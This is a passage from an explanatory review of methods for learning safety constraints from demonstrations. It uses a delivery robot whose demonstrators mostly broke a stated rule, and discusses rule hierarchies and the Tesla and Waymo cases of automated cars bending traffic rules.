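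Recovering the constraint everywhere takes as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and each policy must reach the constraint's limit. An 8 × 8 grid with four moves would need 256 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and aim instead for good average behaviour on new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks they need grows with the square of the run length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

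They tested the multi-task game on a maze with walls that the simulated robot could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Demonstrators who knew about the walls completed ten tasks with different starts and goals.

- A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks.
- Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them, by average or by maximum, didn't produce a usable map either.
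- Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered the maze approximately, and the learner matched the demonstrators' reward and violations.

The researchers used 10 tasks in one small maze and did not test how well the method works when the tasks leave part of the maze unvisited.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

CoCoRL, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, needs neither the reward nor the temptation argument. It assumes that every demonstrator was safe and that the hidden costs are weighted sums of known features. Averages of safe behaviour are then safe too, so the method permits any policy whose feature totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals:

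**f(π) = λ₁ f(π₁) + … + λ_k f(π_k), with every λ ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1**

Suppose the features are minutes in a hospital corridor and minutes in a car park, and three demonstrators spent (2, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). A policy that spends (1, 2) is an equal mixture of the first two demonstrators, so it is safe. A policy that spends (2, 1) is not a mixture, so the method rejects it. That policy would be safe if the hidden limits were 2 minutes in the corridor and 4 in the car park, but it would break a limit of 4 on twice the corridor time plus the car park time. All three demonstrators satisfy both versions, so we can't tell from their recordings which applies. The paper proves that, in general, any policy outside the mixtures might be unsafe, so no method could safely permit more without further assumptions.

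If the demonstrators were also nearly optimal for varied goals, the permitted set grows to include the best safe policies with enough demonstrations. The bound on the number needed is loose. It can be about two billion demonstrations with noisy demonstrators, two features and a discount factor of 0.9.

In practice, CoCoRL needed far fewer demonstrations. On 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the learner could visit only a limited number of times, it always returned safe policies, while the versions of inverse reinforcement learning tested did not. In a simulated road junction, it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. When the search found no policy inside the permitted set, the car used a default controller that stood still before the junction and earned no return.

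Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted in this way only replays earlier behaviour and might do very badly on a new task. The junction test partly answers this objection, because the learner drove straight on safely even though the demonstrators had only turned left or right. The method mixes feature totals, so it can produce new manoeuvres, but the designers had to choose suitable features beforehand.

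### Constraints that depend on the body

Even with safe demonstrators and a perfect solver, the learned constraint isn't quite the limit the demonstrators had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the game recovers the situations from which a breach can no longer be prevented, rather than the failure set itself.

They begin with a lemma that two demonstrators with the same objective have the same best policies if one never enters the failure set and the other never enters the larger tube containing it. Anyone who enters the tube will fail, so a policy that never fails has stayed out of the tube. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set inside it. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two limits the demonstrator was following.

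The theorem then covers a single round of the game. The learner starts with no constraint and enough randomness to visit every situation. The demonstrators are random too, so they sometimes visit every situation outside the tube. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each situation s the score:

**ĉ(s) = ln( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_demonstrators(s) )**

Here ρ measures how often each of them visits s. The score is infinite inside the tube, because demonstrators never enter it, and finite everywhere else. Real demonstrators also leave some states outside the tube unvisited, and the classifier would mark those as forbidden too. Demonstrations of many tasks cover some of these states.

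Qadri and colleagues tested this in simulation with a round obstacle and about 200 combinations of start and goal. They used an agile car and one that could change speed and direction only about half as fast. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed, and the less agile car's constraint was larger. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrators rarely reached.

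A constraint learned from one robot's demonstrations can be wrong for another robot. If a robot approaching a wall at 2 m/s needs one metre to stop, its demonstrations would teach a one-metre safety margin at that speed. A robot that can brake twice as hard needs only half a metre, so the learned constraint would keep it farther from the wall than necessary.

Weaker brakes are more dangerous. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs two metres to stop. If its designers treat everything outside the learned zone as safe and let it come to one metre from the wall before braking, it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. The designers instead have to treat the learned zone as a new failure set and compute the robot's own tube around it. Qadri and colleagues assume that the planner does this, and conclude that the resulting policy is safe but can be needlessly cautious. For a single flat wall, the policy adds no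 unnecessary caution.

Constraints do transfer well from a very agile body, because its tube is hardly larger than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several bodies and keeping only what all the learned constraints forbid. For the two stronger robots at the wall, that would be the last half metre. They also suggest learning constraints over features that don't depend on how the body moves. CoCoRL's tests fit that idea, since its constraints still kept behaviour safe when the grid or the other drivers behaved differently.

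### When demonstrators broke the rule

Every result so far assumes that the demonstrators obeyed the constraint. If the designers had never marked the strip and hoped to learn the limit from the 100 recordings, they could not rely on this assumption, because 90 of the recordings cross the strip.

| Method | What it infers about the strip |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Allowed, because a ban makes the 90 crossings impossible |
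| Game with one task | The learner may cross as often as the demonstrators, in 90% of runs |
| Game with several tasks | Allowed, because the method first discards every constraint that demonstrators broke |
| Classifier score | ln(0.9 / 0.9) = 0, where a forbidden place would score infinity |
| CoCoRL | Allowed, and so is crossing every time |

The inference would be even worse if all 100 demonstrators had crossed. Banning the way round would then make the recordings about 38,000 times as probable, so maximum likelihood would yield a constraint that forbids the only lawful route.

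The benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues tested this directly by adding random actions to the demonstrators' behaviour so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the true constraint. As the share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint more often and earned less reward from behaviour that obeyed it. The maximum-likelihood method degraded least, but its performance still dropped significantly at 80%. Liu, Luo and colleagues leave developing a method robust to such violations to future work.

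That test is probably easier than the delivery recordings. A random slip rarely helps the demonstrator, so it looks like noise, and a method that tolerates noise can discount it. Each crossing at the strip saves four steps, so it looks like what a sensible demonstrator would do.

Learned constraints also fail to prevent some violations when every demonstration obeys the true limit. The benchmark has five simulated robot tasks and two versions of a highway-driving task. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the learned policy broke the true limit. The classifier method learns to tell demonstrators' runs from the learner's. The adversarial method turns a similar score into a penalty on the reward. The last column shows VICRL, the paper's own method, which learns a range of plausible constraints and has the learner satisfy every constraint it samples.

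| Task | Classifier | Adversarial | Maximum likelihood | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, following distance | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The adversarial method looks safest on the highway, but it drove so badly there that it earned far less reward than the other methods. For a designer who needs a hard constraint, no method would be good enough on more than a few of these tasks.

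*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* mentions a method that sorts demonstrators into groups with different constraints. On the delivery recordings, such a method might separate the 90 crossers from the other ten, but someone would still have to say which group was right. They could do this by labeling bad runs, as in *SafeDICE* and *SafeMIL*, or by stating the constraint.

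### Softer and more cautious inferences

Hard constraints also make the inference fragile when a careful demonstrator has an accident. If one of 100 demonstrators skids onto the flower bed, a ban on the bed has probability zero, and the method has to treat the bed as allowed. Gaurav and colleagues (2023), whose method appears in the survey by Liu and colleagues, instead learn soft constraints, which limit the average amount of violation. The method can then still penalize entering the bed even though one demonstrator did so.

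This helps when demonstrators cross by accident, but not when they cross habitually. Suppose the designers set the budget at 0.05 and assume the demonstrators stayed within it. If the demonstrators crossed in 90% of their runs, the cost of one crossing can be at most 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.056. The learner can then also cross in 90% of its runs without exceeding the budget.

Confidence-aware methods let designers choose a confidence level, then look for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. A higher level means forbidding more, so designers can control how over-cautious the constraint is. The probability is calculated under a model in which the demonstrators obeyed the true constraint, so it doesn't cover the chance that they didn't.

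SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, doesn't infer a constraint at all. A network estimates φ(s), the probability that a situation s comes from the demonstrations, and the learner receives:

**φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × ln φ(s)**

In a situation with φ = 0.9, the learner keeps 90% of the task reward and loses 0.01. At φ = 0.1, it keeps 10% and loses 2.1. The method also caps the estimated value of an unfamiliar action at the value of the most similar demonstrated situation. The printed formula picks the least similar one, presumably by mistake. The learner can still pass through unfamiliar situations, and it has a reason to return from them.

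The demonstrations are 40 recorded human-controlled runs for each of four simulated tasks, all without a violation. The table gives average reward, then average safety cost.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
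| Press a button | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with unconstrained training. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but the paper rejects it on two of those because it fails the task. SafeQIL's reward is negative on the same two tasks, so it hardly succeeds there either. In the paper's own test, removing the cap lowered the average cost on the first task from 34 to 29, which weakens the case for the cap, though the results varied much more between training runs. No version came near the human demonstrators' cost of zero.

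### Learning without unsafe runs

Most of these methods find the edge of the constraint by letting a learner try different behaviors, including some that violate it. Methods that avoid new trials usually rely on older recordings that include violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, aim to avoid both. They assume a known reward and demonstrators who obeyed the constraint and couldn't have improved their runs by small changes.

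Their method first learns, from the demonstrations alone, a model of how actions change the situation nearby. It then uses two kinds of evidence. One comes from the mathematics of constrained optimisation, in which a limit c(s, a) ≤ 0 has a price λ that obeys:

**λ ≥ 0 and λ × c(s, a) = 0**

A constraint's multiplier can be positive only where the demonstrator is right at the limit. Suppose the path to the second door bends round the flower bed, and every demonstrator hugs the inside of the bend. Moving a few centimetres further in would shorten the route, so something must be holding them back, and the edge of the forbidden area is probably there. On an open stretch where no small change would shorten the route, the multiplier is zero and the method learns nothing about a limit.

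The other kind of evidence is synthetic, so no robot has to drive over the flowers to collect it. The model generates runs that are close to the demonstrations but would earn more reward, such as one that clips the corner of the flower bed. Since the demonstrators could have done this and didn't, the method treats these runs as probably forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot tasks, this method recovers constraints better and leads to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed data. The synthetic runs depend on the accuracy of a learned model trained only on safe situations, so errors just outside those situations could put the inferred constraint in the wrong place.

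The method doesn't help with the strip. Its training loss penalises any constraint that a demonstration breaks, so the 90 crossings push the method towards allowing the strip. The runs that crossed it already took the shortest route, and nothing in them suggests a limit.

### Adding learned limits to stated ones

Inferred limits are still useful for the flower beds that nobody thought to mention. The safe way to use them is to keep the stated constraint and add the learned one beside it, each with its own budget:

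**maximise J_R(π) subject to J_stated(π) ≤ d and J_learned(π) ≤ d′**

An extra limit can only remove policies from the permitted set. If the inference is wrong, the robot may become too cautious, but it is still forbidden to cross the strip. The two costs need separate budgets because, under a single budget for their average, a low learned cost could offset a breach of the stated rule.

The drawback is over-caution, and its extent varies a lot with the recordings. The table assumes that the robot plans its own routes and that the learned constraint forbids any place no demonstrator visited.

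| Situation | Stated limits only | Learned limits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 demonstrators crossed the strip, 10 went round | 12 steps, round the strip | 8 steps, across the strip | 12 steps, round the strip |
| All 100 crossed the strip | 12 steps, round the strip | 8 steps, across the strip | no route |
| After the 90/10 recordings, a lawful 10-step route opens | 10 steps, new route | 8 steps, across the strip | 12 steps, round the strip |
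| Unmentioned flower bed, all demonstrators took the path | 8 steps, over the flowers | 12 steps, on the path | 12 steps, on the path |

In the third row, over-caution adds two steps to each delivery. In the second row, it stops deliveries altogether, although an agent using only the stated rule would have found a permitted route.

Designers can reduce this problem by weighting each recording according to what it is good evidence for. When someone breaks a known rule, their route is poor evidence that the places they go are permitted, but it is still good evidence about the places they avoid, at least where going there would have helped them. So the robot shouldn't treat a place as permitted because the 90 crossers went there, but if they all went around the flower bed, that is still evidence that the bed is off limits.

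If a stated constraint and a learned one together leave no route, the learned one should be relaxed, because the stated constraint came from someone who could explain it, while the learned one may just reflect a gap in the recordings. The robot can stop and show the designers which learned constraint is blocking it, and they can remove it or record a few runs along the permitted route. In the first row, ten such runs were enough to keep the route around the strip open.

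## When demonstrations can justify relaxing a stated constraint

So far, the stated constraint has always taken priority over the demonstrations. But 90 of the robot's 100 demonstrators crossed the strip and reached the door, and whoever marked the strip may have been too cautious. The designers have to decide whether such demonstrations can ever justify loosening the constraint.

### Three views of a broken rule

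On the strict view, a stated limit fixes what the robot may do, and demonstrations only help it choose among the permitted options. The best argument for this view is that a rule against a tempting shortcut must still hold when people take the shortcut. If the learner dropped the ban because most demonstrators ignored it, the ban would be weakest where the bad habit was most common. Anyone able to add recordings could also remove the rule, by accident or on purpose. And a model checker or a safety filter needs a definite limit to check against.

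The evidence view treats many limits as cautious stand-ins for harm. The paint on the strip is there to prevent collisions without anyone having to judge each crossing, and a wheel touching it does no harm in itself. A speed limit is similar, with one number for good and bad drivers alike. If people keep breaking such a limit and nothing goes wrong, that is some evidence that it is stricter than it needs to be. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of ways to build traffic law into self-driving software, also warn that a car that follows rules too strictly may disrupt traffic or let aggressive drivers exploit it. Bogdoll and colleagues, who measured how often drivers break rules, would teach a car to bend some of them slightly for a similar reason.

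On the permission view, demonstrations can be a reason to ask whether a limit should change, but only whoever set the limit may change it. The best argument for this view is that safety and authority are separate. Recordings may help the firm estimate the chance of a collision, but they can't show who is entitled to accept that risk on behalf of the people working in the strip. The view's weakness is practical, because whoever set the limit has to be reachable, look at the evidence and answer, and for a traffic law that may be a legislature.

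The evidence view makes the strongest claim about the data, and the delivery recordings can test it.

### What 90 clean crossings show

If the recordings are complete, the rule of three lets us be 95% confident after 90 clean crossings that the chance of a collision is below about 3/90, or 3.3%. This bound is loose, and at the true rate of 2%, all 90 crossings would be clean 16% of the time.

If a collision is as bad as 100 extra steps, crossing is worthwhile when the collision risk is below 4%, and the bound is still under that. With complete recordings, someone who holds the evidence view could therefore argue that the ban does more harm than good. That argument no longer holds if a collision is somewhat worse than 100 extra steps.

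| A collision is as bad as | Crossing pays if the chance is below | Clean crossings needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4% | 74 |
| 200 steps | 2% | 149 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.4% | 748 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.04% | 7,488 |

A collision that injures someone is surely worse than 200 extra steps for a delivery robot, and the recordings can't show how much worse.

The recordings are also incomplete. The firm discarded the runs that ended in a collision, so the 90 clean files don't limit how high the collision rate could be. A count of departures would recover much of the missing information. If the firm's dispatch log showed that 92 runs set off across the strip and two ended in collisions, the best estimate of the collision rate would be 2.2%, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 3.3% to 6.7%. That is above the 4% at which crossing is no longer worthwhile, so two missing files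 would be enough to defeat the argument for crossing, even at the lowest penalty.

The files would also contain no evidence about harms other than collisions. If the strip keeps a lane open for ambulances, even a thousand crossings without a collision would not justify relaxing the constraint.

Finally, a person's skill may not transfer to a robot, just as a limit learned from one robot may not suit another with different brakes. Suppose the demonstrators carried the parcels on foot, and a person crosses the 3-metre strip in 2 seconds while the robot takes 3 seconds. A forklift 10 metres away, moving at 4 m/s, arrives in 2.5 seconds. A person who sets off at that moment gets across in time, but a robot that copies the decision is still on the strip when the forklift arrives.

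### Careful crossers and careless ones

The pattern of the violations is better evidence than their number. Suppose the recordings note whether a forklift was on the strip, and it was there in ten of the 100 runs. Here are two ways for 90 demonstrators to cross:

| | Strip empty (90 runs) | Forklift on the strip (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful demonstrators | 90 cross | none cross |
| Careless demonstrators | 81 cross | 9 cross |

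If the ten detours had fallen at random among the 100 runs, the chance that they would match the ten busy runs is about 1 in 17 trillion. So the careful demonstrators almost certainly followed some unwritten rule, such as "cross only when the strip is empty". The careless demonstrators crossed 90% of the time whether or not the strip was busy. Their behaviour does not support any exception based on forklifts, and it is a reason to doubt their judgement in general.

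Even the careful pattern doesn't show that anyone approved the exception. A manager may have told the demonstrators that they could cross an empty strip, or they may have known they were breaking the rule and just wanted to avoid forklifts. The recordings would look the same either way, so collecting more of them wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations.

The inferred exception may also leave out a condition that nobody recorded. The demonstrators might have crossed only when a yard worker waved them on, which would happen mostly when the strip was empty. A robot that learned "cross when empty" would miss the need to wait for the worker's signal. Still, a careful pattern of crossing gives the designers a specific exception to ask about, whereas careless crossing suggests only that the demonstrators found the detour long.

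### Ranking the rules

If the designers want exceptions, they need a way to write them down. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule gives an outcome a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit might score the number of seconds spent above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule with higher priority.

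In their basic example, a car that is going too fast to stop can either hit an obstacle or swerve across a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car swerves. This exception to the line rule follows from the ranking and is not written anywhere.

For the delivery robot, three rules matter: stay off the strip, deliver the parcel, and keep the route short. Their order decides what it does:

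| Order of priority | Detour open | Detour blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strip, delivery, length | goes round | does not deliver |
| Delivery, strip, length | goes round | crosses |
| Delivery, length, strip | crosses | crosses |

The designers who said "never" chose the top row, while the 90 crossers behaved as in the bottom row. The middle row allows crossing only when there is no other way, which is what many people mean when they say a rule should have exceptions. The recordings provide no basis for choosing between the top and middle rows, because the detour was open in all of them.

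The table leaves out the chance of a collision. If the designers ranked "no risk of collision" above everything else and applied it literally, the robot would never leave the depot, because every real trip carries some risk. A strict ranking therefore needs a tolerance, and someone has to choose what level of risk counts as zero.

Censi and colleagues let developers learn lower-priority parameters from behavioural data, such as the clearance to leave when passing an obstacle, so that the car fits the local driving culture. They argue that this never compromises safety, even with adversarial data, because the safety rules stay on top. The ranking does block the worst case, in which bad data deletes a safety rule. But the claim is too strong if the car's predictions contain errors. Suppose the car learns to pass parked cars with 10 cm to spare. The planned path involves no collision, so it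 satisfies the top rule, but a steering error of 15 cm then causes one. Learned parameters therefore need a minimum that the data can't change.

Rankings can also produce choices that the public might not like. In one test of the nuTonomy system on an experimental car, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. With all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. With collisions that would be its own fault ranked above those that others caused, it stayed in its lane, even though the impact would be faster. Censi and colleagues conclude that national and even global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for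 safety and liability after public debate, which applies the permission view to a whole country.

Two later systems build controllers from ranked rules. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that looks for a path that keeps every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules, keeps the violation as small as possible and tries again, moving up the ranking until it finds a path. The same calculation can grade a recorded drive, which fails if the controller can find a path that violates the rules less under the ranking. This is close to a test for needless risk. The 90 crossings fail under any ranking that puts avoiding the strip above keeping the route short, because the detour was open. If the detour had been blocked, a crossing would pass only if delivery ranked above avoiding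 the strip.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine ranked rules into a single reward. With three rules and a base of 2.01, keeping the top rule adds 2.01³, or about 8.1, to the reward, while the next adds 4.0 and the lowest 2.0, so keeping only the top rule gives a higher reward than keeping both of the others. In an ordinary weighted sum, enough small gains can outweigh a serious violation, and these weights are chosen to prevent this. The planner can update its path seven to ten times a second. Their proof assumes that the reward jumps when the car meets a rule, but the planner uses a smooth approximation, so it may not preserve the ranking when a path comes very close to breaking a rule.

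### Exceptions, vague limits and conflicts

Designers can also write exceptions one by one. Manas and colleagues describe a system whose base rule forbids crossing a solid line, while a second layer permits crossing with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. When the car uses this exception, the system can record that the crossing broke the base rule and why it was permissible. Developers and courts can review this record.

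Demonstrations have a legitimate role when a limit is vague, because they fill in something the rule left open. German law requires a "sufficient" distance to the car ahead, and a program can't check that without a number. Maierhofer and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, took theirs from court decisions and from the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. Yu and colleagues instead used hundreds of recorded lane changes to decide how far a car must drift sideways before it interferes with another. The rule "never enter the strip" leaves almost nothing open, except perhaps whether a wheel on the painted edge counts as entering, and the designers can quickly answer that themselves.

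Some tolerances fall between the two. McLachlan and colleagues allow a car to exceed the speed limit by 5%, to match how police enforce it in practice. The limit is precise, but the evidence for relaxing it comes from the people who enforce it, which makes it better evidence of an approved exception than any number of speeding drivers. It still isn't conclusive, since police may ignore small excesses only because speed measurements are inexact.

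Sometimes two stated rules conflict, and the robot must break one of them whatever its demonstrators did. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that a planner that maximises the chance of keeping every rule has no guidance in such a case. The chance is zero for all policies, so a careful policy looks no better than a reckless one. Their solution gives each rule a weight and lets the robot suspend a rule for a step at a cost proportional to its weight. A simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four rules:

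| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

If someone is talking and about to walk into a room with a harmful mess, the robot should interrupt, because the penalty is 5 for one step of rudeness and 40,000 for an injury. But penalties add up over time. Leaving aside the discount on later steps, interrupting people for 41 steps would add up to 205, more than the penalty for one step of damage to the robot. Veer and colleagues' ranking wouldn't allow that trade-off. Neither approach settles where the weights or the ranking should come from.

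### Rules taught together with examples

People seldom state a rule with all its exceptions, and they often correct themselves with examples. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns from both general rules, such as not throwing away things that belong to someone, and rulings about single objects. When a new rule conflicts with rulings the robot already has, the robot adds conditions to the rule to make it consistent with them. In their example, someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean only while they are using it.

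In simulation, the robot had to infer three unstated rules from rulings on coloured blocks. When it knew who owned what and had a ruling on every block, its rules were 99.5% accurate. With rulings on a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 78.7%, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. Examples alone did not always identify the right rules, and the developers note that a person could fix a wrong rule by stating the right one.

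The robot narrows its rules when an instructor permits something, not when it sees people doing it. Similarly, a yard manager telling the delivery robot "you can cross on Sundays" would properly narrow the ban. None of the 90 crossings came with such permission.

A system that lets people grant exceptions has to check that they are entitled to grant them. In a demonstration on real hardware, a second person told the ownership robot to throw away an object that it treated as someone else's. The robot refused, but when the person claimed to be the sole owner, it threw the object away.

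In one set of simulated tests, the robot counted an action as permitted if nobody corrected it. That was safe because the test corrected every mistake. In a delivery yard at six in the morning, with nobody watching, a robot that learned this way would treat each unnoticed crossing as permission to cross again.

### Asking before crossing

A robot can also treat the limit as uncertain and track how uncertain it is. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, give each possible constraint a probability. They rule out any constraint that a demonstration doesn't fit and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. If four constraints are equally likely and a demonstration rules out two, the other two rise to 50% each. The robot then plans a route that is safe with a chosen probability, and updates the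 probabilities from what it senses on the way.

This suits a limit that nobody stated, like the flower bed. It is dangerous for the strip, because the method assumes, as is usual, that the demonstrators obeyed the true constraint, so a single recorded crossing would rule out the ban. Chou and colleagues mention other methods in which an uncertain robot switches to a safe backup or asks the demonstrator for more data. For a stated limit, the robot should ask whoever set the limit, since more data from the demonstrators who crossed would only contain more crossings.

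Whether a question is worth a person's time depends on how long the answer will be useful. Suppose a question takes up time worth 200 steps, there is a 10% chance of a yes, and a yes saves four steps per delivery. Asking once about the rule is worthwhile if the firm expects more than 500 further deliveries. Asking at the fork on every run is never worthwhile, because each request takes up 200 steps' worth of time for an expected saving of 0.4 steps. A supervisor who gets the same request forty times a day is also likely to stop reading it. The robot should therefore ask about the rule once and make individual requests only in unusual cases.

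The question should contain what the recordings can support and what they can't:

- how often people crossed, and under what conditions
- how many runs started, including those with no recording
- what the robot needs to cross safely, such as a 12-metre gap to the nearest forklift
- how much longer the detour is

If the answer is that the ban may be too strict, the next step is a trial approved by the rule-setter, with every attempt recorded. That would supply the clean crossings in the earlier table without leaving out failures. But a few thousand real crossings may be too many to risk, and a simulator can replace them only if its forklift drivers behave like real ones. The answer should state where the exception applies and when it ends, and if there is no answer, the ban stays in force.

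### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's experience shows the risk of writing a sensible-looking exception without clearing it first. In October 2020 it gave a small group of drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists the conditions. The driver had to have switched the function on, the car had to be below 5.6 mph already, visibility had to be good, and every road into the intersection had to have a limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, it stopped completely.

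This feature was programmed, not learned by a network from recordings, so it isn't evidence about imitation learning. But it follows the same logic as the careful crossers, who entered the strip only when it was empty.

Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it, in a recall that covered 53,822 vehicles. The company knew of no collisions or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but Tesla told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had found a safety-related defect. NHTSA (2022) reasoned that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

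The 15 clean months are weaker evidence than they seem. The recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops, so we can't calculate a bound like the 3.3% for the strip. Drivers also had to be ready to take over at all times, according to AP. Some may have braked when the car misjudged an intersection, in which case the clean record is partly due to the drivers.

A more general problem with an exception for empty intersections is that the car can only act on whether it *detects* anyone. Suppose a pedestrian is nearby at one stop in ten, and the cameras miss one pedestrian in a thousand. Then about one rolling stop in 9,000 happens with an unseen pedestrian close by. A full stop gives the car more time to notice its mistake and the pedestrian more time to get out of the way. The exception removes that protection when detection has failed.

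The driver's consent didn't settle the question of authority either. An owner who switches on the function can accept a risk for themselves, but a stop sign mostly protects other people.

A year after disabling the feature, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections again included not coming to a complete stop. This is a warning to designers of learned policies that removing an explicit exception may not eliminate the behaviour it permitted, so they have to test for that behaviour separately.

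### Waymo and the double yellow line

Waymo, the robotaxi company, made its cars more assertive in 2025. In WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a technology reporter told NPR that the cars used to always let the other driver go first at a four-way stop. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

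He defended one kind of rule-breaking. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and when a delivery truck is stopped in the lane, they have to choose which rule to break. This conflict between stated rules is similar to the stalled-vehicle exception that Manas and colleagues describe. According to Wilkins's *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Waymo's cars now pass such trucks carefully, as people do.

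The argument works for the truck, but not for everything that people saw the cars do. Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it, and observers saw other cars change lanes without signalling. No second rule required either manoeuvre, so a grader like Xiao and colleagues' would fail both if it ranked those rules above saving time. Waymo says that it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road and doesn't make them bend rules on purpose. If so, the U-turn was an error rather than a deliberate exception, and a general instruction to be more assertive may have made such errors more likely. The published accounts don't establish that it did. They describe a deliberate change by the company, but not how much of it came from recordings of human drivers.

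Waymo also says it has 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and because it covers all driving, it can't show whether passing trucks over a double yellow line is safe, just as a good year at the delivery firm wouldn't show that the strip is safe. Wilkins connects the new style with a Waymo that hit a dog in San Francisco, but offers no evidence that a car driving more cautiously would have missed it.

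On the permission view, the main complaint about Waymo is that the company decided by itself which of two traffic laws took priority. It had some excuse, because it couldn't obey both at once. Regulators could resolve this by writing down the exception and its conditions. They haven't done so, and Manas and colleagues call the tension between lawful and natural driving unresolved.

### When there is no permitted route

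The stack of crates on the detour creates the same kind of problem for the delivery robot as the stopped truck in the other example. Every route to the door now breaks the rule, and the right action depends mostly on whether the robot can safely stay where it is.

| Situation | Is stopping safe? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Crates block the robot's detour | yes | wait, report, and ask about this delivery |
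| A truck blocks a lane beside a double yellow line | usually, though traffic builds up | wait briefly, then use an exception that regulators have approved or ask a remote operator |
| A train is approaching and the car is on the crossing | no | get off by the least harmful route |

Censi and colleagues' rulebooks deliberately have no notion of an impossible task. The machine always picks the least bad outcome, which is right for a car that can't stop in time. For a robot beside a stack of crates, the least bad outcome under the designers' ranking is an undelivered parcel. It should reach that outcome in an orderly way:

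1. Check that the route is really blocked, and that a learned limit isn't the only thing closing it.
2. Move to a permitted place where it isn't in anyone's way, which the edge of the strip may not be.
3. Report which goal conflicts with which limit, and what the least serious violation would be.
4. Ask for permission that covers this delivery only.
5. If no answer comes within a set time, take the parcel back to the depot.

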